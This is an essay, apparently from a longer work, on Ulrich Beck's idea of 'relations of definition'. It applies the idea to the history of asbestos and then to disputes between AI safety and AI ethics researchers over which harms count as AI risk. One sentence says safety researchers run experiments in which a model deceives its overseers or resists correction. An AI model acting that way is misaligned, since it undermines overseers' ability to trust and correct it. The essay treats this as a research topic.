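# Relations of definition: who decides what counts as a technological risk

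## Why modern hazards depend on someone defining them

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) used the term "relations of definition" for the rules, institutions and capacities that determine how a society identifies its risks, what it accepts as proof of them, how much of them it tolerates and who compensates the people they harm. He modelled the phrase on Karl Marx's "relations of production" and, like Marx, meant it to describe a form of domination. The concept rests on the claim that people can live beside a modern hazard for years with no means of noticing it, until somebody measures it, traces it to a source and declares it a risk.

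Beck made that claim in *Risk Society* (1986, in English 1992), published while he was a professor at Bamberg. The book came out just before the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, and Social Science Space's obituary, *The Author of Risk Society* (2015), notes that this timing made it seem prescient. It sold about 60,000 copies in German within five years. *Personal Data*, a biographical page from LMU Munich, where Beck later taught, reports translations into more than 25 languages.

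Beck argued that politics for most of the industrial age centred on how to share out wealth. As material need eases in rich countries and the side effects of production accumulate, people also come into conflict over who must bear the pollution, toxins and radiation. Beck dated the start of this change in West Germany to the early 1970s at the latest, and thought both conflicts were under way when he wrote. In his account, poor people still bear more than their share of the risks, but the risks also return to those who profit from them. For example, pesticides that a rich country sells abroad come back in the fruit, cacao and tea it imports. Beck gave no survey data for these claims, and warned in his preface that he was writing "projective social theory", without methodological safeguards.

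### Danger, risk and manufactured uncertainty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several technical meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. Beck used the word differently in *World at Risk*, a lecture he gave in Seoul in 2008. He said that risk presupposes a human decision, such as the choice to build a reactor or spray a field, while danger comes from nature and presupposes none.

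Beck uses the term "manufactured uncertainty" for cases where scientific and technical progress itself produces the unknown harms. His example in an earlier London lecture, *Living in the world risk society* (2006), was CFCs, a family of cooling agents. CFCs were a product of research, and only further research could reveal their effects. When engineers first used them, nobody could have suspected that they destroy the ozone layer. The chemists Rowland and Molina put forward that hypothesis in 1974, some forty-five years after CFCs were discovered.

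For Beck, risk is also the anticipation of a catastrophe. Once the catastrophe happens, the risk is that of the next attack or accident. He used the term loosely. In his 1986 book he defines risk as a systematic way of dealing with hazards that modernisation brings about, which is an activity, but a page later he says that by risks he means above all radioactivity and toxins, which are substances. It helps to distinguish hazards, which can do harm whether or not anyone has recognised them, from risks, which are harms that people anticipate from other people's decisions.

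### Why the person exposed cannot tell

Beck thought that people could perceive older hazards directly. He repeats a story that sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century choked to death on its fumes rather than drowning. People can't see, smell or otherwise sense most of today's hazards, and much has to happen before one is recognised as a risk.

Finding agricultural chemicals in breast milk requires a laboratory, an instrument and a theory about what to look for. Somebody must then connect the measured concentration with a source, which may be far away. Beck imagines a woman nursing her three-month-old son in a flat in suburban Munich. Her milk links her to the chemical industry, to farmers, and to the European rules that push those farmers to overfertilise. People infer such links rather than observe them, and others can dispute the inference. Somebody must also judge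 that the contamination is wrong, which draws on an idea of what a decent life for a child looks like.

Often someone must also project the finding into the future. Beck cites a 1985 report in which West Germany's Council of Experts on Environmental Issues noted that nitrate from fertiliser had barely reached the deep groundwater, because the subsoil broke most of it down. The council did not know how this breakdown worked or how long it would continue, and feared that the nitrate would arrive years or decades later. The risk already existed as an expectation while the deep water was still nearly free of nitrate.

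A different answer at any of these points makes the recognised risk larger or smaller, even though the substance does not change. The scientific and legal professions and the mass media supply these answers, which is why Beck counted them among those holding key political positions in a risk society.

Beck gives the example of people who learn that their daily tea contains DDT, an insecticide, and that the cake they have just bought contains formaldehyde. They could not have discovered either fact themselves, and they cannot establish the dose or whether it is harmful in the short or long term. They depend on other people's methods for all of this, and on experts who may disagree with one another. Beck says that they have lost part of their "cognitive sovereignty". The experts' answers also determine whether the tea drinkers count as victims, who is responsible, and whether they have a claim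 to compensation.

Unlike modern hazards, the loss of a job can be recognized without a measuring procedure, a survey or a tolerance threshold. Marx's formula that being determines consciousness fits job loss reasonably well, because the circumstances come first and shape what the person thinks. According to Beck, the order reverses in risk positions, where consciousness, by which he means knowledge, determines being.

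Beck's reversal seems right as a claim about social position, but it is false if taken literally. DDT collects in a body whether or not anyone has tested the tea, and Beck knew this, since he also wrote that risks grow especially fast when people deny them. Knowledge does determine whether the tea drinker is a customer or an injured party, and whether a ministry has to do anything about her. The contrast with unemployment is a little too clean, because governments also decide who counts as unemployed, although people don't need a government to tell them that their wages have stopped.

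### "Determined" and "perceived" risk

Beck objected to having scientists simply tell lay people what the risks are, even though lay people cannot detect these hazards themselves. In that arrangement, science "determines" risks and the population merely "perceives" them, so any gap between public fear and the scientific figure is taken as a measure of the public's irrationality. The public are seen as first-semester engineering students, well-meaning and hard-working but clueless, who will come round once they have more information.

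Beck objects that technical statements about risk already contain judgements about how people want to live. The 1985 council report stated that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous on average. Beck replied that if one of two men eats two apples, the two have eaten one each on average. The council had not hidden the problem, since it went on to mention dangerous concentrations in some children near industrial emitters. But putting the average first reflects a judgement about whose exposure matters, which measurement cannot supply.

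Nuclear power gave Beck a harder case. Reactor safety studies estimated the probability of accidents that engineers could quantify. Many opponents did not dispute the calculations. They held that no probability was small enough if a single accident could devastate nations and generations not yet born, and further engineering detail would not have answered them. Beck points out that experts who call these opponents irrational are making an empirical assumption about what the population finds acceptable, which the engineers may have got wrong.

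Experts can also be wrong about the conditions in which people encounter a hazard. In their introduction to the English edition, Scott Lash and Brian Wynne describe a dispute over herbicides in Britain. Farm workers said that the chemicals were making them ill. The government asked its Pesticides Advisory Committee, made up largely of toxicologists, which reviewed the laboratory literature and found no risk. The workers returned with a larger dossier of medical cases, which the committee dismissed as anecdote. Under further public pressure, the committee repeated its finding but added that there was no risk as long as people made and used the herbicide under the correct conditions. The toxicology may have been sound, but the workers knew that conditions on farms were different. Instructions got lost, proper spraying equipment was often unavailable, protective clothing was poor, and workers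 sprayed in the wrong weather because the job had to get done.

None of this makes the experts wrong about how large a risk is. Beck overreached when he wrote at one point that risks and perceptions of risks are one and the same. Campbell and Currie reject this claim as a failure in *Against Beck* (2006), and it is hard to see how he could defend it. If the two were the same, nobody could be mistaken about a risk, and the tea drinker would have no reason to want a laboratory.

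People often misjudge risks. In *The Laws of Fear*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) starts from a late-1980s project in which the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with those of its own experts. Hazardous waste sites, nuclear accidents, radioactive waste and the pollution that industry puts into waterways were all among the public's five greatest health worries, but the experts rated none of them "high". The experts did rate indoor air pollution and indoor radon "high", but the public ranked them at the bottom. Radon is awkward for Beck in two ways. It occurs naturally, yet people can no more detect it than they can detect DDT, so dependence on measurement is not special to industrial products. Beck also credits public alarm with forcing scientists to take risks seriously, but the experts rated radon "high" even though the public was not alarmed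 by it.

Sunstein also draws on studies by the psychologist Paul Slovic. In one, researchers told people how many Americans died in motor accidents each year, about 50,000 at the time, and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. They overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, which make news, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes, which mostly kill one person at a time without publicity. Slovic credits lay people with a "rival rationality" that deserves respect. Sunstein thinks that Slovic's own data undermine this view, and that policy should generally follow the statistics.

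Sunstein has the stronger argument about the size of risks, at least where deaths can be counted. But counting deaths does not show how many a benefit is worth, and he grants that science alone cannot settle what to do. His evidence is also less useful for events that have hardly ever happened. Kusche (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk*, observes that models of very rare events, such as nuclear plant failures, have no statistical records to draw on and use expert judgement instead. Experts may still judge these risks better than anyone else does, but there is no record of deaths to check their judgements against.

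### Who is arguing about AI

Some AI harms have the same structure as the tea example. A woman whose job application a screening program ranks low because of her sex cannot see the ranking, let alone the reason for it. Kusche notes that worries about AI extend well beyond health and safety to privacy, discrimination and democratic politics, and that "AI risk" often means little more than the violation of some value. The value judgement is explicit here, whereas Beck had to uncover it in toxicology. Seven overlapping groups do most of the arguing.

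Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They build and test the models and decide what to release and how much to disclose. Nobody else knows as much about a model before it reaches the public. But they know their product less well than a chemical company knows a pesticide, because a neural network produces its outputs in ways people cannot easily interpret, and its makers have to infer much of what it can do from experiments. They also see little of what happens to people such as the job applicant, who may never have heard of these companies.

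Several governments, including Britain with its AI Security Institute, have set up safety institutes to test AI models and advise on their risks. These institutes can bring in knowledge that companies lack, such as expertise in weapons or national infrastructure, and ministers listen to them. But their assessment of a model depends on what the developer shares and when, and they may never see a system that a company keeps for its own use.

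External evaluators do similar work without state authority. METR, a research non-profit, tests models and reviews developers' own claims about risk, and it can publish conclusions that the developer dislikes. It cannot force a company to give it access, and the terms of access may limit what it examines and publishes.

AI safety researchers at companies, universities and non-profits study how to prevent harm from capable systems, often with catastrophe in mind. They run experiments in which a model can deceive its overseers or resist correction, publish the results, and propose safeguards. Their difficulty resembles that of the council with its nitrates. The event that worries them most has not happened, so they must use a model's behavior in tests to argue how a later model might behave outside them.

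AI ethics researchers study what AI systems do to people and groups, with a focus on discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody answers for. They audit products, interview the people affected, and supply evidence to journalists, courts and parliaments. An outside audit may show that a system treats two groups differently without showing why, because the company holds the training data and the records of individual decisions. An audit of a product in use also reveals little about what an unreleased model could do.

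Legislators can write duties into law, compel companies to produce documents, fund institutes and set penalties. But few of them can assess a technical evaluation unaided, so they rely on witnesses, and the witnesses who know most about a model often work for the company that sells it.

There are also several publics, because users, workers and people whom a system has assessed without their knowledge do not all want the same thing. They can vote, protest, refuse a product and sometimes sue. But they cannot find out for themselves what a model in a laboratory can do, and they often do not know that a model contributed to a decision about them. They do know how people really use these systems at work, under deadline and without having read the guidance. The toxicologists on the pesticides committee lacked this kind of knowledge about farms.

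## Beck's relations of definition: four questions about power

Beck's term "relations of definition" covers arrangements like the one in the herbicide dispute, where the toxicologists, but not the farm workers, could decide what counted as evidence. In his 2008 Seoul lecture, he described these relations as the legal, epistemological and cultural "power matrix" in which a society conducts its politics of risk, and he divided them into four groups of questions.

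### How Beck arrived at the term

*Risk Society* already contained much of the idea. Its first chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (1986), lists the "definition" of risks, along with their production and distribution, as a source of conflict.

Beck's comparison with Marx began as a point about the senses. In *Die Entmündigung der Sinne*, an essay for a trade union monthly, Beck (1987) asked what would have happened after Chernobyl if the weather services had failed, the media had kept silent and the experts had not quarrelled. He answered that nobody in West Germany would have noticed anything. The lettuce looked as green and crisp as ever, though its owners could no longer sell it. Marx's followers had fought for more than a century over private control of the means of production, but Beck wrote that the atomic age had ended private control of the "means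 of perception" and that no party programme had mentioned it.

Beck (1988) moved on to the institutions themselves in *Gegengifte* ("Antidotes"), whose subtitle translates as "organised irresponsibility". In the 2009 article *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck explained that he had developed this idea in an argument with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann held that each part of modern society can handle a problem only in its own terms: the economy as prices, politics as majorities, law as guilt and science as truth. Beck accepted much of this diagnosis and concluded that when business, science and politics jointly produce a hazard, each can have official responsibilities while none has to answer for the result.

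The term "relations of definition" probably dates from *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*, the 1995 English edition of Beck's *Gegengifte*, which has a chapter on capital and labour in risk society. It was the earliest work he cited when, in Seoul, he compared relations of definition with Marx's relations of production. He set out a version of the four questions in *World Risk Society* (1999). The second chapter of *World at Risk* (2007, in English 2009) is titled "Relations of Definition as Relations of Domination".

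### The four questions, asked of asbestos

Asbestos is a good test because the hazard is old and litigation has made many of the companies' papers public. It is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, cement, brake linings and textiles. People who breathe the fibres can develop asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen).

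Beck first asks who determines that a product is hazardous, and whether responsibility lies with those who produce the risk, benefit from it or are affected by it. In Britain, the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but her report led to little action. Nellie Kershaw spun asbestos yarn for Turner Brothers in Rochdale until she was too ill to work, and her doctor diagnosed asbestos poisoning. The company rejected the term and pointed out, correctly, that the official schedule of industrial diseases did not include the illness. Kershaw died in 1924, aged 33, and the company paid nothing.

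The official answer changed in 1930, when two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, reported that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs. Parliament's regulations of 1931 required dust control in factories that made asbestos goods, but did little for the men in shipyards who fitted those goods around pipes and breathed the same fibres.

The next group of questions concerns knowledge. Beck asks who sets the norms for recognising a cause, and who has the right to demand what information from whom. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to the lawyer of its competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The following year a group of manufacturers agreed to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they owned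 the results. In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, told them that most of a small group of mice had developed lung tumours. He reasonably thought that the experiment needed repeating with better controls. But the laboratory's 1951 report, published after his death, left out the tumours. Workers had no right to ask for the results. Simpson's letters became public only in the late 1970s, after plaintiffs' lawyers obtained them.

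Beck then asks what counts as proof when all knowledge of a risk is contested and probabilistic. Proof was difficult to obtain for asbestos because mesothelioma commonly appears thirty or forty years after a person first breathes the fibres. A factory can therefore look safe for a generation, and many of those who fall ill have long since left it. Single cases of lung cancer prove little because the disease has other causes. To establish the link, researchers needed a list of names so that they could follow a fixed group of people for decades.

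Richard Doll got his data on asbestos workers from a company. In 1955 he reported on 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in the dusty parts of its Rochdale factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with fewer than one expected at national rates. The company tried to stop him from publishing. In New York, Irving Selikoff instead used the membership rolls of the insulation workers' union. He and his colleagues reported in 1964 that 45 of 632 men had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with an expected six or seven.

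Courts wanted a link between one person's illness and one company's product, which these figures could not show. Clarence Borel had installed insulation from many manufacturers over 33 years and died of mesothelioma before his case came to trial. In 1973 an American appeals court upheld the verdict for his widow, although nobody could say whose fibres had caused the disease. It also held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, so they could not plead ignorance of what medical journals had published. Britain's House of Lords relaxed its own rule on causation for mesothelioma in 2002.

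Beck's last questions are who decides on compensation, how a society puts precaution into effect, and how far the people worst affected should help to write the rules. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, while it was still solvent, to deal with the claims against it. The trust that took over the claims soon ran short of money, and for long periods it paid ten per cent or less of its own valuation of each claim. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, counted about 730,000 claimants up to 2002. Companies and insurers had spent some $70 billion, and claimants kept about 42 per cent of it. Most of the later claimants did not have cancer. As for precaution, Britain did not ban the last form of asbestos in commercial use until 1999, a century after Deane's report.

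Beck's four groups of questions overlap more than his numbering suggests. He puts norms about when to recognise a cause under knowledge and rules about proof under a separate heading, though such norms are already rules about proof. But the questions direct attention to the right places. A history of asbestos limited to discoveries would not easily explain why Kershaw's employer could win an argument about her lungs by citing a list.

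### What the winner of a definition dispute gets

The sociologist Christoph Lau, who published a study of definitional power with Beck in 1989, asked what is at stake for the parties. Lau (1992), in *Social Conflicts about the Definition of Risks*, names eight things that a risk definition influences:

- how many people count as threatened, which may depend on their age, sex or class. In 1931 the British rules had factory workers in mind. Researchers later added shipyard workers, women who washed their husbands' overalls, and people who had grown up near the mines.
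- who counts as a producer of the risk. It may be one large company, or thousands of small firms and consumers, and legal blame follows accordingly.
- how probable the harm is. Managers use the figure to calculate profit and loss, and their opponents use it to plan a campaign. It tells the individual nothing certain about his own case.
- what the risk costs and who bears the cost. Lau includes the costs of prevention, research and protest as well as compensation.
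- what the technology earns, since an investment pays only for as long as people accept it.
- whether the danger has a visible symbol. Protesters can gather outside a nuclear reactor. Asbestos behind a ceiling panel gives them nowhere to stand.
- what individuals can do about it, such as move away, change their habits or organise.
- which scientific discipline is competent to judge. Money and influence go to that discipline, so scientists can have an interest of their own in one version of a risk.

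The last item is the easiest to overlook. Physicians could diagnose asbestosis one patient at a time, with X-rays and autopsies, but statisticians were needed to show that asbestos was linked to lung cancer. As long as only physicians were thought competent, the lack of statistics made it look as if there was no problem.

Lau also describes three ways of playing down a risk by redefining it. One is to present it as natural, as when the nuclear industry compares its radiation with the dose everyone receives from rocks and the sky. Another is to present it as a sacrifice a community has chosen. Lau's example is the argument that West Germany, which was poor in raw materials, had to accept nuclear power to compete. The third is to shift responsibility to individuals, as when private motorists were singled out in the debate over damage to German forests, even though the damage had a highly complex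 chain of causes.

In the asbestos case, the third move was to blame smokers for their own lung cancer. This was effective because it was partly true. Smoking greatly increases the lung cancer risk of people who have breathed asbestos, but it does not cause mesothelioma.

### Definition and production

In Marx's account of capitalism, a small class owns the factories, machines and raw materials. Workers own little besides their ability to work and have to sell it, and the owners keep the difference between what the work yields and what they pay for it. Marx called these arrangements relations of production. He considered them a form of domination even when every contract is voluntary, because a worker who refuses one employer must go to another. Beck claimed in Seoul that relations of definition have the same place in risk society as relations of production have in capitalism.

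*Risk society and Marxism* (2016), an article in the *Journal of Classical Sociology*, identifies a problem that the two theories share, which is what follows from the growth of society's productive powers. But the analogy can support Beck's argument only if something in it corresponds to the factory.

Some means of definition are property in the ordinary sense. The companies that paid for the Saranac results owned them, and Turner Brothers owned its personnel records. Others, such as a rule of evidence or a physician's authority to sign a death certificate, belong to nobody and cannot be bought, at least not directly. Lau's claim that power in these conflicts comes from control over uncertainty is a better general description. Activists who credibly link dying fish to polluted seawater reduce the chemical companies' options, and a laboratory that reports low radiation gives shoppers more.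 On this view, the manufacturers had an advantage in the 1940s because they could decide how uncertain everyone else would remain.

The dominant party also gains something different. Marx's capitalist takes part of what the worker produces, while a company that controls the definition of a hazard avoids a cost, which falls on the person who gets ill. One can call both exploitation, but the second can have victims who never worked for the company, such as the women who washed the overalls.

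The 1987 version of the analogy has another problem. Marxists wanted to abolish private control of the means of production, whereas Beck regretted the loss of private control over the means of perception. His story is closer to Marx's account of the peasants who lost their land before there were factories for them to work in. Beck admitted in the same essay that the comparison was crooked.

Definers are also hard to identify as a class. Capitalists compete, but they have a common interest in profit and in keeping wages down. The people who define risks include company doctors, government inspectors, judges, insurers, journalists and university scientists, and they are often on opposite sides. Gardner, Selikoff and the judge in Borel's case were all definers. Lau concluded that exposure, power, costs and knowledge can coincide but vary independently, so the conflict has no fixed structure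 like that of capital and labour. A union also knows what a pay rise is worth, but the parties to an argument over a risk have nothing comparable to money for measuring their gains.

In his 2009 article, Beck drew a sharper line between "those who run risks and define them" and those to whom they allocate the risks. The phrase joins two activities that do not always go together, since Merewether and Price defined the risk at Rochdale without running it. It fits the American manufacturers of the 1930s and 1940s rather well, because they controlled both the dust and most of the research on it. The theory cannot guarantee that Beck's two sides exist, so this has to be checked for each hazard.

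The analogy is weakest on how the dominant party loses its position. Marx expected workers to take over the means of production, but definers can lose control while keeping their property. Beck thought that each new catastrophe recalls earlier ones and makes the relations of definition visible, until they become a political issue themselves. He wanted people to democratise them. Lau described a less dramatic process, in which parties who use a scientific argument in public become bound by it, and the evidence becomes harder to monopolise as more groups take part. Selikoff needed a union's membership rolls, and the plaintiffs' lawyers needed a judge who would make the companies produce their letters.

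This is more hopeful than Marx in one way, but even a temporary monopoly on evidence can benefit a company. If a disease takes thirty years to appear and the company keeps its cause in dispute for two decades, the people who worked there during that time have already been exposed.

### Is a risk real or made?

Another objection is that Beck treats risk as both real and constructed. Critics who make it include the Danish sociologist Klaus Rasborg, who wrote the critical introduction *Ulrich Beck* (2021). If risks are real, institutions discover them, and the important question is whether they do so correctly. If institutions construct risks, it is unclear what basis Beck has for warning anyone about them.

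Much in Beck's texts supports the objection. In *Gegengifte* he opposed the view that dangers are merely relative to a culture. Twenty years later, in Seoul, he said that one must understand relations of definition "in a constructivist sense". A page later, he said that threats escape society's concepts of cause and blame just as they become more dangerous. This last claim can be true only if some fact about danger does not depend on how society defines it.

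Beck gave his most direct answer in the 2009 article, where he wrote that "there is no ontology of risk" and that risks do not exist independently, as things do. He saw risks as conflicts between decision makers who could avoid them and people who have no say and receive the dangers as "side effects". What is an opportunity for the first group is a threat to the second, so the two sides are not describing a single object.

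There is a good point in this. A shipyard owner in 1943 could see asbestos as a way to build fireproof ships quickly, while a fitter's widow would later see it as what killed her husband. Measuring the fibres in the air can't settle which view should guide what the yard does. If "risk" means an expected harm that someone has decided to accept for someone else, then a risk does involve at least two parties and a possible disagreement between them.

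But Beck's formula goes too far. There was hardly any public conflict over asbestos and cancer in 1943, because the manufacturers had kept the question quiet. If risks are conflicts, then the shipyard workers faced little or no risk, and the companies' silence made the yards safer. Beck had mocked this idea in *Gegengifte* with the slogan that silence decontaminates.

Beck had a better answer in 1987 and did not need to give it up. In his essay on the senses, he distinguished the objective danger, which no one can perceive, from the version of it that institutions construct and from what ordinary people believe. He says that the three vary independently. In the shipyard in 1943, the danger was severe, but the official version was a lung disease of factory workers, and many of the fitters knew little even of that. The distinction lets us say that the institutions were wrong and that their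 error had consequences the fibres alone would not have had. Relations of definition explain the institutional version and what ordinary people believe, and a theory of them does not need to explain the objective danger as well.

### Who can afford a definition

Other critics think Beck neglected wealth. In *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, Mythen (2005) disputes that Western societies have moved from distributing wealth to distributing hazards. He argues that the two are connected, that older inequalities have intensified, and that risks still fall unevenly. He also complains that Beck relies on a few spectacular examples, mostly nuclear accidents, genetic technology and environmental damage, and treats them as typical. This blurs the difference between calculable risks and hypothetical dangers. Mythen quotes the sociologist Alan Scott's remark that Beck places every grade of risk "under the nuclear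 mushroom".

Mythen grants that studies of public opinion on mad cow disease, pollution and genetically modified food show people worrying about the sort of thing Beck said they would. But he argues that these worries do not show that the underlying politics has changed.

Marxists had criticised Beck earlier and more harshly. A polemic from GegenStandpunkt (1988) accused him of taking the things that gave worried people grounds for criticism and treating them as fate, an inherent part of a new modernity. On this reading, talk of a risk society obscures the factory owners' role by attributing the risks to "modernisation".

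Asbestos supports the critics on the main point. Its harm did not come from a single catastrophe or fall equally on everyone. Spinners and pipe fitters breathed far more asbestos than company directors did because of their jobs, long before anyone defined the risk.

Beck later conceded a good deal. In Seoul, he called risk and power "two sides of the same coin" and said that decision makers often export danger to countries whose elites see an opportunity in it, or to future generations. He said the poorest countries offer silence as a scarce resource and are the worst affected. This is roughly what happened with asbestos, which producers kept selling in Asia after rich countries stopped using it.

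Even so, Beck's list should include a fifth question, about who pays for the research. The existing four cover who is responsible, who may demand information, what counts as proof and who decides on compensation. They mention those who benefit from a risk, but not those who fund research into it. At Saranac, paying for the research gave the funders the right to withhold the results. A worker with every legal right to information would still have needed somebody to fund a study before there was anything to ask for.

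The history of asbestos also casts doubt on Beck's dating of risk society, which he said in the lecture began in the late 1960s. Writing in *Historicizing Risk* (2011) after a discussion with Beck, the historian Lawrence Culver had asked about the long-term history of risk and whether people are living in a risk society now. Kershaw's employer was disputing the definition of her illness in the early 1920s, during what Beck calls industrial society. So relations of definition operated alongside relations of production, often in the same factory, rather than replacing them at some point in the twentieth century.

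That rules out the strong version of Beck's claim, that definition plays the role today that property played in Marx's time. A more modest version holds up well. The rules about who may name a hazard, see the evidence, demand proof and award compensation give some people power over what others have to breathe, eat or live beside. This power becomes domination when the people exposed cannot examine the evidence, cannot effectively challenge the decision and have no practical way to leave. Kershaw was in that position, and by 1973 Borel's widow was in a somewhat better one. People often get this power by owning the source of the hazard, since owners hold the records and can pay for the science. But judges, inspectors and unions can have some of it too, so it is worth studying separately from ownership.

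A change in the relations of definition can also have large economic effects. When Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, it still owned its mines and plants, and asbestos was no more dangerous than it had been in 1935. But the company could no longer control what juries knew about the danger.

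## Which harms count as AI risk: safety and ethics researchers

Developers train language models to avoid abusive text and add classifiers to catch what gets through. Several research teams have found that these measures harm some users, especially speakers of African American English, because the classifiers too readily mark their ordinary sentences as toxic. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) points out that the teams described this harm as an AI ethics issue, even though AI safety measures had caused it.

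AI researchers have no official list of harms like the list of industrial diseases that Nellie Kershaw's employer could cite, but the name of a field also helps determine which harms count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that the boundary of a field affects what its members read, whom they work with, which research they take seriously and whom politicians consult. Someone who studies dialect and toxicity classifiers may know a great deal about how safety measures fail but still not be invited to a meeting on AI safety.

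### What AI safety is supposed to cover

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, research on bias, privacy and misinformation belongs to the field as much as research on bioweapons does.

Many safety researchers would probably agree with this if asked. In practice the field often uses a narrower definition, the Catastrophic Conception, which covers only catastrophic harms from future systems. In 2021, for example, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined their subject as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Wikipedia's article on AI safety combines the two definitions. It mentions accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences,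 then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks, such as human extinction.

AI ethics, the study of harms to people and groups, mostly concerns systems already in use. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how the two fields diagnose failures differently. If the screening program ranks a woman's job application low because of her sex, a safety researcher will tend to say that the developers specified the wrong objective, perhaps by rewarding the program for imitating past hiring. An ethics researcher will ask why anyone took past hiring as the standard and who the woman can complain to.

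Harding and Kirk-Giannini test whether each definition explains what typical safety projects have in common and whether it helps to reduce harm. They think the Catastrophic Conception fails the first test because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods are the same however large the harm is. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb instructions for the same reason, namely that its training text contained both.

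For the second test, they imagine a research community organised around each definition. If safety means catastrophe, projects on present harms lose priority before anyone has compared their merits, and experts on those harms lose influence over policy. Two teams could run similar experiments, but only the team already worried about catastrophe would explain how its results apply to future systems, so only its work would count as safety research. Developers could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

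Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that under the broader definition, research on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it did more to reduce harm than other work, though they suspect that it does not.

The first argument is convincing, but the second proves less than it seems to. Nobody knows how to compare a guess about losing control of AI with a count of people wrongly refused loans, so no actual community can rank all projects by how much harm they prevent. A community that could would do better than one that ignores some harms, almost by definition. Without a common measure, the ranking depends largely on who does it, so a broadly defined field in which people worried about catastrophe hold most of the money might have the same priorities as a narrowly defined one.

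Even the broad definition does not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out much research on power and legitimacy, and they say that work on accountability aims mainly at justice for people whom AI has already harmed. They add that safety research assumes an outcome is harmful and measurable, so work that disputes either assumption often falls outside the field. Beck would have treated disputes about what is harmful and whether it can be measured as central.

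### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures. The letter mentioned propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control of civilisation, but the last received most of the attention.

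*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper, warned about the biases and environmental costs of large language models, and about people mistaking fluent text for understanding. Timnit Gebru, one of its authors, lost her job at Google in the dispute over it. The pause letter cited the paper in its first footnote as evidence of the dangers of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Within days of the letter, Gebru and her co-authors objected to this use of their work. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated content, but wrote that the harms of AI were already present and came from the choices of companies. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers.

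In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of companies building the systems signed it. *Nature* responded in an editorial that people should stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

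In *Science* that July, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had briefly run the White House science office, asked instead on whose terms AI should be safe. They argued that making a system follow its designers' intentions is not enough, because the designers may have the wrong intentions or deploy the system in an unjust setting. They also argued that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count. Their argument is close to Beck's complaint about experts who "determine" risks while the public merely "perceives" them.

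### The case for each priority

The main argument for giving catastrophe priority is that it cannot be undone. A bank that discovers discrimination in its credit model can withdraw the model and compensate the applicants, though it may do so late and badly, but nobody could be compensated after human extinction. If people permanently lose control of AI systems, the decisive evidence will come too late to use. Researchers therefore have to start before the harm occurs, and they need time because they do not yet know how to ensure that a very capable system has goals compatible with human ones.

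*Nature*'s critics could also appeal to an ordinary principle of risk management. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, defends the principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Someone can therefore think extinction is unlikely and still want people to work on preventing it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute put the case more bluntly in 2023, saying that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

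Safety researchers also complain that ethics researchers' recommendations are hard to put into practice. An engineer who hears that a model should be just or inclusive may not know what to change in its training.

Ethics researchers can point to harms that people have already suffered. To select patients for extra care, American hospitals used a program that predicted each patient's costs rather than how ill the patient was. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, so the program rated Black patients healthier than they were. In 2019 researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They found the cause without a theory of future AI, and the remedy was fairly clear. Such harm can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies without the care she needed.

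On this view, money and talent spent on speculative dangers are taken from people known to have been harmed, many of whom were already disadvantaged. Ethics researchers add that probabilities of extinction are largely guesses made by people from a narrow social group. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports these criticisms along with some that have become less credible, such as the dismissal of language models as "spicy autocorrect".

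Both sides could learn from asbestos. Waiting for a full count of the dead exposed another generation, which supports the safety researchers. But few people with power acted on Lucy Deane's early report, and ethics researchers fear that this will happen again. Irreversibility is a good reason to fund some research before there is proof, but not a reason to neglect proven harms. Proof of present harms also doesn't make future ones unlikely.

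### What the two fields publish

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They defined safety as work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse, loss of control and weapons, which is narrower than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. They put general research on AI reliability in a separate class.

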